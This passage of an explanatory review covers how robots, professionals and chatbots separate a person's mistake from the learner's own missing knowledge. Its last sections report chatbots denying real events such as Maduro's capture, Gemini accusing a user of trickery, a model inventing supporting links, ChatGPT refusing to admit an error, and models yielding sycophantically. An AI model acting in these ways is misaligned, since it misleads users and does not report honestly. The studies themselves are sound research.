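Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the tasks. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something wrong but does not teach it what the person meant.

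A clumsy person who really wants the cup lower will also waste effort, and to the robot this looks like a correction about something missing from its model.

### Telling noise from a missing preference

More evidence can help separate user error from model error. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot keeps joint probabilities for the person's preferences and β. It flags its own model if the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every preference it can represent.

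They illustrate this with three demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Preference inferred | β |
|---|---|---|
| A computer keeps the cup close to the table | The right one | Highest available |
| A person keeps the cup close to the table | The right one, less certainly | Fairly high |
| A computer keeps the cup away from a person's body, which the robot cannot represent | None in particular | Lowest available |

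The robot has to fix the overall size of the weights before it can use β as a measure of confidence. Otherwise, it could not tell a larger β from stronger preferences. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare only sets of weights of the same total size.

Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, reports that estimates of β across 12 human demonstrations varied a lot from person to person, even when the robot could represent what the person wanted. When the robot combined all the demonstrations of a preference it could represent, it became highly confident of the right preference. When it could not represent what people wanted, β stayed low however many demonstrations it used.

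According to Bobu, the method's greatest drawback is that a wrong model can sometimes explain a person's behaviour. The robot then treats whatever remains unexplained as slight noise. This is more likely with flexible models, because they include more preferences that might happen to fit. In the extreme case, a learner that used the logarithms of the person's choice probabilities as rewards would always fit perfectly, so its confidence would never fall. More varied demonstrations make it less likely that one wrong preference fits them all, but nobody has worked out how many a robot would need.

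### Opposite responses to the same number

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that finds a low β while working jointly with a person should stop and ask what the person meant. If the robot is carrying out a task it already knows, they think it may be appropriate to discard the correction and carry on. Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeys the person when it suspects that its own model is wrong.

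Milli and colleagues give two examples to show that a learner should neither always discard input it did not predict nor always defer to it. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. If the car's model leaves out snow, both actions could fit the model equally badly and produce the same low β. Yet it would be dangerous to discard the owner's input or to defer to the child's.

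Whether a robot should follow a person's correction depends on how likely the person is to have a good reason for it and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose somebody turns a robot arm that is carrying a mug. If they did it to keep coffee from spilling, ignoring them does 10 units of harm. If they bumped into the arm by accident, following the correction does 1 unit. If q is the probability that they had a good reason, the average harm is 10q from ignoring the correction and 1 − q from following it. The robot should therefore follow the correction whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

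The robot cannot infer q from β alone, because a spill and a bump can produce equally low values of β. It needs other evidence, such as whether several people independently make the same correction, or what happens after the robot follows it. A designer who always discards low-β input in effect assumes that q is small, and so again attributes the error to the person.

Discarding input is also hard to fix later, because the robot never learns what would have happened if it had followed the corrections it couldn't explain.

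### Asking about the gap

A robot may be able to repair its model by asking questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the problem that demonstrations can leave a person's preferences unclear. Suppose somebody shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table, and the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it.

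Merker and colleagues give each feature i its own rationality coefficient, β_i, which describes how much attention the person paid to it. The probability of a movement τ is then proportional to

exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

where θ_i is how much the person cares about the feature and φ_i(τ) is its total over the movement. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects behaviour. If the product is close to zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the person was indifferent or inattentive.

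The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. It compares this variation with the variation in demonstrations by simulated people who either attended to the feature or ignored it. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take that distance into account. When it learns from these, it gives a high β to the feature it asked about and a low β to the others.

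A study with 12 people and a real robot arm compared this explanation with two alternatives. In one, the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why. In the other, it first showed what it had learned. The average change in reward, as a share of the possible range, was +0.021 with the explanation, −0.018 with the request alone and −0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

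Most of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When the robot gave all features the same β, the explanation led to a change of −0.017, no better than the alternatives. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the results did not differ significantly. The explanation helped because it justified the robot's assumption that people were attending to a particular feature.

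The study tested the question but not the diagnosis, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. Nobody in the study was indifferent to the laptop, so the results do not show whether the robot can tell indifference from inattention.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people chose between two simulated movements instead of giving more demonstrations. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it inferred about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulations, this method improved the result by 13 percent on average after five questions, compared with a standard method that did not use the diagnosis.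 The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions.

In a study of 12 people who answered ten questions per task, both the choice of questions and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved what the robot learned. People also found the questions easier to answer with the explanation. Here too, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards good information and performs worse until people's answers to its questions replace it. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, asking people to attend only to that feature helped at first, but results later got worse. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give it.

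Both systems also need a list of features that might matter. They can discover that a robot has the wrong weight for distance to the laptop only if that distance is on the list. Neither would ask about a ladder that was missing from the map.

An open question such as "why did you go that way?" could lead the person to mention the ladder. But someone who wrongly believed the short corridor was blocked would give the same sincere answer as someone who had just seen the ladder there.

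## Using outcomes to tell a mistake from knowledge the model lacks

What happens after a choice provides evidence that the choice alone does not. For example, someone could learn more about the detour by walking down the short corridor to see whether it is blocked.

Researchers have used this kind of evidence to study doctors, judges and social workers. The software in these studies predicts what will happen to a patient or a defendant rather than inferring what the professional wants. But the same kinds of explanation apply when a professional departs from the prediction. The professional may have misjudged the risk, have private information, or care about something other than the predicted outcome.

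### Heart-attack tests in an emergency department

Emergency doctors must decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery. Missing a blockage can be fatal, but the tests cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The definitive test, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, can cause a stroke or kidney failure.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9 percent of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6 percent then had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict positive results from 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit, including age, past diagnoses and main symptom, and applied it to patients outside the training data.

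They use the model only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors may have misjudged. They do not assume that the model is right when it disagrees with a doctor, but judge the doctors' decisions by what happened to those patients. A poor model might therefore miss some errors, but it could not make a good decision look bad.

Over-testing is the easier error to establish because every tested patient has a result. If doctors had seen warning signs that the model missed, their tests on patients with a low predicted risk would have found many blockages. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only about 1 percent of tests were positive, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost $1.35 million for each year of life gained, and tests on the highest-risk fifth cost $46,000. By a common standard of $150,000 per year of life, 62 percent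 of the tests were not worth their cost. The average for all tests was about $90,000, so the average alone would have made testing look worthwhile.

### When nobody sees the outcome

Under-testing is harder to establish, because nobody knows what a test would have found in a patient who never had one. This is the selective-outcomes problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone sees. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court, and someone who always takes the long corridor never finds out whether the short one is clear.

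This problem is worse when the doctor has information the model lacks. Suppose 100 patients look identical to a model. Forty of them have a worrying electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and 40 percent of those patients have a blockage. The other 60 have a reassuring ECG, and 5 percent of them have a blockage. The doctor sees the ECGs and tests only the first group. The model has no ECGs and learns only from tested patients, so it gives all 100 a risk of 40 percent. It predicts 24 missed blockages among the 60 untested patients, but there are three.

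In the hospital's evaluation data, doctors' tests had found 266 blockages. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have found another 2,738. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of these patients, including all of the highest-risk ones whom doctors had not tested, which showed that the doctors had used relevant information that the model lacked.

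The researchers therefore looked for an outcome that untested patients also have. Untreated blockages tend to cause harm quickly, so they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage in the 30 days after each visit. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2 percent. The rate was 1.1 percent among all eligible untested patients, but 15.6 percent in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8 percent in the next-highest. Rates were clearly above 2 percent for about 7 percent of untested patients.

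These patients were not safe, so the doctors cannot have had private information that they were. They might still have recognised the danger and decided that the patients were too frail to treat. However, doctors who suspect a heart problem will order an ECG or a blood test for troponin, a component of heart muscle, even if they cannot treat the patient. In the highest-risk quarter, 7.5 percent of untested patients had one of the later events. The rate was lower among those whom doctors seem not to have suspected of having a heart problem: 4.3 percent for patients without an ECG and 6.6 percent for patients without a troponin test. The lower rates suggest that some decisions not to test reflected private information, but both are still well above 2 percent.

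Preferences alone do not explain the pattern either. A doctor who ordered too many tests because they were profitable would test low-risk patients, but would have no reason to leave high-risk ones untested. This combination suggests that doctors misjudged risk. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. Patients who had it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk.

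### Shifts that test more

A randomised trial would provide better evidence that untested patients needed tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the hospital's shifts as a partial substitute. Some triage teams send more patients for testing than others, and a patient's arrival time determines which team they meet. The researchers compared patients across shifts, adjusting for the hour, the day and the patient's predicted risk. For each patient, they measured the shift's tendency to test by how often its other patients were tested.

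More testing made no detectable difference to patients' health on average. But for the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, arriving during the shifts that tested most rather than least reduced deaths within a year by 2.6 percentage points, or about a third. If the teams that tested more had simply been better at their jobs, lower-risk patients should have benefited too.

The size of this effect is harder to believe than its direction. On Monday evenings, by one measure, the shifts with the highest testing rates tested 19.9 percent of the highest-risk patients, and the shifts with the lowest rates tested 16.8 percent. With a gap of three points, nearly every extra test would have had to prevent a death to produce the effect. A second measure, from a statistical model of each shift's testing rate, puts the two rates at 32.3 and 5.8 percent, which would mean about one death prevented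 for every ten extra tests. The comparison also cannot show whether testing would help patients whom no shift would test.

### Contradictions in a judge's decisions

Almost everybody agrees that emergency medicine should keep patients alive, but it is less clear what judges want when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when we can call such decisions mistaken without knowing the judge's preferences or private information.

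In this framework, a judge releases a defendant if the risk that they will fail to appear in court is below some threshold. The threshold depends on how bad the judge thinks it is to release somebody who does not return, compared with jailing somebody who would have. The judge can have any private information, including impressions from talking to the defendant. Mistakes become detectable under two restrictions:

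- The threshold can depend on some characteristics, such as race and age, but not on others, such as a record of missed court dates. These others can affect the decision only by changing the judge's estimate of the risk.
- There is a limit on how many of the detained defendants could have failed to appear. In New York City, judges get their cases more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges release show how similar people behave.

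Suppose a judge hears 200 cases in which the defendants are all of the same race and age.

| | Good attendance record | Record of missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 50 |
| Released and failed to appear | 9 (11 percent) | 20 (40 percent) |
| Detained | 20 | 50 |
| Detained and would have failed to appear | At most 6 (30 percent) | At most 40 (80 percent) |

The bottom row uses evidence from other judges. Suppose lenient judges release 95 out of every 100 defendants with good records, and 10 of the 95 fail to appear. If the other five would also have failed to appear, the total would be 15 in 100, so 15 is the upper limit. Our judge released nine of these people, which leaves at most six among the 20 whom the judge detained. The limit of 40 for defendants with missed dates comes from a similar calculation, in which lenient judges release 70 out of 100 and 30 of them fail to appear.

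If the judge estimates risks accurately and applies one threshold, the average risk in any released group cannot be above the threshold, and the average in any detained group cannot be below it. The released defendants with missed dates had a failure rate of 40 percent, so the threshold must be at least 40 percent. The detained defendants with good records had a failure rate of at most 30 percent, so the threshold must be at most 30 percent. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Private information cannot explain this, because a group's average stays the same however that information divides its members.

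Without the first restriction, the judge could have a threshold of 30 percent for people with good records and 40 percent for people with missed dates, which would be a strange preference but not a mistake about risk. Without the second, all 20 detained defendants with good records might have been about to abscond, and the judge might have known it. Rambachan proved more generally that any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs if there is no limit on the missing outcomes. The same is true if every recorded characteristic can affect the threshold, provided that the detained defendants in each group could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

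The test checks both whether a judge has rational expectations, which economists usually assume, and whether the judge's preferences satisfy the restriction. A judge with accurate beliefs may therefore fail the test because the restriction wrongly excluded their preference.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013, with at least 5,000 cases each. A model trained on defendants released by other judges sorted each judge's defendants into ten levels of risk. After a correction for testing many judges, the share of judges who failed the test depended on which factors the test allowed to affect the threshold.

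| Characteristics that can affect the threshold | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| None | 24 percent |
| Race | 24 percent |
| Race and age | 20 percent |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32 percent |

Rambachan concludes that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes. In this sample that is five judges, and the busiest judges may not be typical. Judges who passed may also have made mistakes, since passing means only that some permitted preference and some private information could explain their decisions. The results were similar when the outcome included new arrests as well as missed court dates.

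The largest contradictions all involved defendants with a very low or very high predicted risk, and these judges reacted too little to the difference. Rambachan estimated that letting an algorithm decide only these extreme cases would never do worse than the judges and would improve the worst-case result by up to 20 percent. Giving the algorithm all of these judges' cases sometimes made results worse, possibly because the same judges who made mistakes in the extreme cases had useful private information about the other defendants.

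### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, make a stronger assumption about preferences and find far more mistakes. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city who see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They assume that these judges want what the law requires of them, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low.

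Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. A judge with useful private information will have a lower rate, and one who misjudges defendants will have a higher rate. The researchers estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants by extrapolating from the behaviour of similar defendants whom other judges released.

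Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70 percent of the judges could have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

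The 20 and 90 percent figures rest on different definitions of a mistake, so the difference between them does not show that New York has better judges. Rambachan counts judges as mistaken only if no permitted preference or private information could explain their decisions. Angelova and colleagues take the preference from the law, so they only need to test who predicts misconduct better. A judge in their study who cared about something else, such as punishing serious charges, could appear to be bad at predicting misconduct. They found similar results among defendants facing similar charges, which makes this particular explanation less likely.

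### A risk score that was wrong

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began to see a software-generated score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a technical fault that made some database queries wrongly return zeros, which gave some families the wrong score. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's correct records, so they had information that was missing from the score.

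The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. Reports with the highest scores for removal from home were labelled "mandatory", so workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66 percent |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57 percent |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60 percent |
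| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30 percent |

Workers therefore overrode the label 34 percent of the time overall and 43 percent of the time when it was wrong. Some of the families whose wrong labels they followed may have needed a visit for other reasons. Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low. The evidence that they recognised scores that were too high was comparably clear only among the highest displayed scores.

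The correct score is also only a prediction, so the workers' agreement with it does not prove that they were right. The results of investigations are better evidence. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others. But this evidence covers only investigated families, because nobody visits those whose reports the workers reject.

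A preference learner with the same faulty data could have mistaken the workers' extra investigations for carelessness or for a special concern about families at moderate risk.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Outcomes are harder to interpret if the decision affects them. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who had access to an algorithm's risk predictions and also met students in person. In their example, based on a real case, an adviser arranged classes in nearby rooms for a student who could not walk far, and the student then got good grades. The adviser knew something missing from the algorithm's data, but the grades alone do not show that the arrangement helped.

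Schechtman and colleagues proved that the adviser's action, the student's result and the facts available to the algorithm are not enough to identify this kind of expertise. Suppose students in a crisis pass 50 percent of their courses, and a referral to a tutor raises this to 60 percent. Other students pass 80 percent. An adviser who refers exactly the students in crisis helps all of them, but the records show that referred students do worse than the others.

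The records can still provide evidence against expertise. If a type of advice shows no relationship with later results among students who look alike to the algorithm, it probably was not well targeted. In data from 5,269 meetings, five types of advice did show such a relationship, and they made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes often mention money problems, personal circumstances and career goals, which supports the view that they used information the algorithm lacked. However, help assigned at random would pass the same test if it worked, so two-thirds is closer to an upper limit on the share of well-targeted advice than to an estimate of it.

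### Agreeing on which outcome matters

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided part of this problem by running a randomised trial at an American child-protection agency, covering 4,681 children. The teams that decided whom to investigate could consult a risk score for a random set of families. The score predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years, but the researchers judged the results by hospital records.

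Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent when teams had access to the score, although the teams did not investigate more children overall or more children with high scores. Children they chose not to investigate also had less harm in their later hospital records, but this result was only marginally significant. This suggests the score helped teams recognise which children were safe, even though they did not follow it mechanically.

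Grimon and Mills think these teams considered how much a visit would help, as well as how likely a child was to go into foster care. Another visit may do little for a high-risk family that the agency already knows well. Anyone who assessed the teams by how closely they followed the score would have concluded instead that they were ignoring good advice. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based only on the score would have led to worse results, but the trial could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was not legally or practically possible.

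Outcomes can separate a mistake from private information only if both sides agree on which outcome matters. Suppose the robot discovers that the short corridor was clear and would have saved two minutes. The detour was a mistake if the person was trying to save time, but the two minutes are irrelevant if they went the long way to talk to a colleague. Doctors share the aim of keeping patients alive, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer took their 2 percent threshold from doctors' own guidelines. Rambachan's method requires less agreement, but the analyst still has to specify the outcome and rule out some preferences.

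This limits how a preference learner can use outcomes, because its task is to find out what the person is trying to achieve. It can use outcomes when the person has stated a goal, or when nearly everyone shares one, such as not tripping over a ladder.

The learner may also have too few outcomes to judge from. If a patient with a 1 percent risk goes home and has a heart attack, the doctor did not necessarily make a mistake, since correct decisions sometimes end badly. The hospital study used almost a quarter of a million visits, while a household robot may have only one owner and a few detours to learn from. The robot needs far less data when the disagreement is about a fact that someone can check directly, such as whether there is a ladder in the corridor.

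## Language assistants that correct users from outdated knowledge

Chatbots answer many questions without searching the web, using knowledge that stops at their training cut-off, the date after which they have no training data. If a user mentions something that happened later, the chatbot may wrongly tell them they are mistaken, even though it could often check the fact in seconds with a web search.

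### A map with a date on it

The knowledge a model stores during training, like the corridor robot's map, stays fixed while people use the model. An assistant that relies on this knowledge alone has to explain a message that doesn't fit it as the user's error, as learners with fixed world models do.

An assistant has advantages the robot lacked. The user can tell it what happened, it can search, and it can know roughly how old its map is. But it weighs the user's word against its stored knowledge only implicitly, if at all, as it generates a reply. Because it does not calculate an explicit probability for each explanation, designers cannot simply raise the probability of "the map is out of date" from 0 to 0.02.

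An explicit calculation still shows what a good reply depends on. Suppose a user asks how foreign troops captured a certain president, and the assistant has no record of this. Let the chance of such a capture since the cut-off be 2 percent. If it happened, one user in 100 asks about it. If it did not, one in 10,000 asks anyway, as a joke or by mistake. The probability that it happened is

0.02 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001) = 0.67

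An assistant that assumed no time had passed since its cut-off would set the prior probability of a capture to 0 instead of 0.02, and the probability would stay at 0 however many users asked about it. But if a false story about a capture were going round, one user in 1,000 might ask about it even if no capture had happened, and the probability would be only 0.17. The right reply therefore depends on the current date and current rumours, which are not in the assistant's stored knowledge.

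### The year 2025 and the capture of Maduro

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. The model did not accept this, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a republished TechCrunch article. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could access current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

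Gemini 3 sometimes handled the same mismatch differently. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking it to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning showed it treating the text as fiction set in 2025. This kind of error is harder to notice because the assistant goes along with the user.

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked four chatbots about it and published the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Claude first replied that it had no information about a capture as of its January 2025 cut-off, then searched and summarised the morning's news. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Google's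 Gemini also got it right. Perplexity, which is marketed as a search tool, denied the capture and suggested that the user had come across misinformation.

Outdated knowledge does not fully explain these failures. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that the ChatGPT version Wired used had a knowledge cut-off in September 2024. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing to it. CJR also suggests that a system may wrongly infer that its training data are enough to answer a question, in which case outdated knowledge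 also affects whether it searches.

Later reports come mostly from individual users. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Brian Earp, 2026), dated 6 January, describes ChatGPT 5.2 standing by a false claim about the latest prize. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes ChatGPT denying in the spring that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, then retracting this on 22 May. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of a Google coding tool reports that Gemini invented links to support statements about a war, and explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. These accounts suggest that the problem continued, but do not show how common it was. Chatbots also insist on errors unrelated to a cut-off. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), from September, reports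 on a video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter "e" in a word and would not admit the mistake.

### Acknowledging a belief without sharing it

An assistant that helps people with false beliefs has to distinguish what the user believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark to test this. In one task, the user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

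The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was right 98.2 percent of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. Nature Asia (2025), in a summary of the paper, gives averages for older and newer models:

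| Models | Drop when "I believe" something false | Drop when "Mary believes" something false |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o | 38.6 percent | 15.5 percent |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3 percent | 1.6 percent |

The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of answering the question about the user's belief. The newer ones had little trouble with Mary, so they could evidently handle a false belief, but they responded differently when the belief was the user's. Correcting a user's facts is often helpful in ordinary conversation, so not every failure on this test would do harm. But such corrections would be a problem if, for example, an assistant needed to record what a patient believes.

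The 2024 preprint also describes GPT-4o failing to acknowledge a user's true belief about that year's Nobel Prize, which the committee awarded after the model's cut-off. An assistant that confuses "you believe this" with "this is true" will therefore fail to acknowledge some of its users' true beliefs as its knowledge becomes outdated. None of the models in this study is among today's strongest, so the results may not apply to current ones.

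### Supplied text against stored knowledge

ChatGPT denied a real capture, but models often accept false statements about less dramatic matters. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. The table shows how often three of the models adopted the wrong answer. The last row is based on 100 of the questions.

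| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence comes before the question | 99.1 percent | 98.4 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Sentence comes after the model has answered | 85.1 percent | 84.0 percent | 96.0 percent |
| Model has instructions to use its own knowledge | 7.6 percent | 6.1 percent | 11.8 percent |

Without the supplied sentence, these models answered only 46 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so they often didn't know the correct answer to begin with. After committing to an answer, Claude switched answers on 95 percent of questions about obscure subjects and 72 percent of those about well-known ones. Instructions made the largest difference, but every supplied sentence was false. If an instruction to use its own knowledge makes a model ignore false text, it would presumably make the model ignore a true update too.

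Other work suggests why models might resist news more than a film credit. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models are more likely to rely on stored knowledge when the supplied text is less plausible. Major news is often implausible to anyone who has not heard it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models most consistently resist supplied text about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Stored knowledge of changing facts is also the most likely to be out of date. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect when measuring how often people edit a subject's database entry, but the test questions were mostly about facts that do not change.

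*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring the Maduro error. The researchers collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' cut-offs, all of which the models rejected when given no evidence. They then gave the models an accurate source. In a separate test, they gave the models accurate or false evidence about older claims.

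The next table covers claims on which a model gave the same verdict every time before seeing any evidence. Each figure is the percentage of those claims on which the evidence changed the model's verdict.

| Model | New event, accurate evidence | Older claim, accurate evidence | Older claim, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 95 | 31 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 30 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 25 | 60 |
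| DeepSeek-v3 | 47 | 41 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 44 | 44 |

Across all the new events, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong verdict 73.6 percent of the time even when given an accurate source. Llama3-8B did far better, but every new event was real, so a model that accepted anything would have scored 100 percent. Its 70 percent in the last column suggests that it was not judging the evidence well. Of these five models, only DeepSeek-v3 changed its verdict on older claims clearly more often when given accurate evidence than when given false evidence. All five date from 2024 or 2025.

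### Giving way to users who are wrong

An assistant that believed whatever its users told it would have been right about Maduro's capture but wrong about much of what people posted afterwards. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) describes fakes including an AI-generated picture of soldiers in fatigues leading Maduro away.

Chatbots also abandon correct answers when users push back. In an experiment that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026, researchers repeatedly challenged correct answers about the climate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), all fifteen models eventually accepted something false, though this does not mean every model changed every answer.

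Current models differ widely when the pressure is milder. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to problems about forces in structures, each with a message from the student saying the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work 98.5 percent of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 76 percent. All four confirmed correct work more often than they solved the same problems themselves. This part of the test included no wrong solutions, so some of the confirmations may reflect a tendency to approve work rather than good judgement.

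*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open models from 2024 and 2025 responded to unsupported pressure and to real evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up 17 to 74 percent of their correct answers. When given a reference note with supporting evidence, they corrected 54 to 64 percent of their wrong answers, but only 40 to 56 percent when the user presented the same note as personal opinion. So three of the four models often gave way to users who offered no evidence, and all four gave good evidence less weight when it seemed to come from a user.

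*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) concludes that this kind of yielding comes from a generally useful process, in which models revise their answers as new information arrives. The process goes wrong when a model gives a user's claim more weight than the evidence for it deserves. People often explain the yielding as a bid for the user's approval, but Shapira and colleagues offer evidence that approval is not the main cause. They gave false claims from various sources to two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and to Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models adopted claims from experts and reference works more often than claims from users. They also adopted the user's false claim about equally often whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer.

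### Why one setting for deference cannot fix both errors

Let q be the share of disputes in which the user is right. If an assistant accepts a fraction a of the users' correct claims and a fraction b of their false ones, its error rate is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Making the assistant firmer usually lowers both a and b, so it accepts fewer incorrect claims but rejects more correct ones. If the assistant cannot tell correct claims from incorrect ones, a equals b. If users are also right half the time, its error rate is 50 percent however much it defers.

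Suppose that users are right in 90 percent of disputes about recent events and 20 percent of disputes about settled facts, and that the two kinds are equally common. An assistant that always accepts the user's claim is wrong in 45 percent of disputes, and one that never accepts it is wrong in 55 percent. An assistant that accepts claims about recent events and rejects claims about settled facts is wrong in only 15 percent. The improvement comes from distinguishing the two kinds of dispute, which an assistant cannot do if it applies the same level of deference to both.

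The same problem appears in tests on current models. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model adopted an answer that contradicted its own, on questions where the suggested answer was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from users and 27 percent from a source described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic when only the users' suggestions are counted, but it rejected the trustworthy source almost as often. System prompts that warned the models only against deferring to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources, and the drops in deference to users and to trustworthy sources were closely correlated (0.87).

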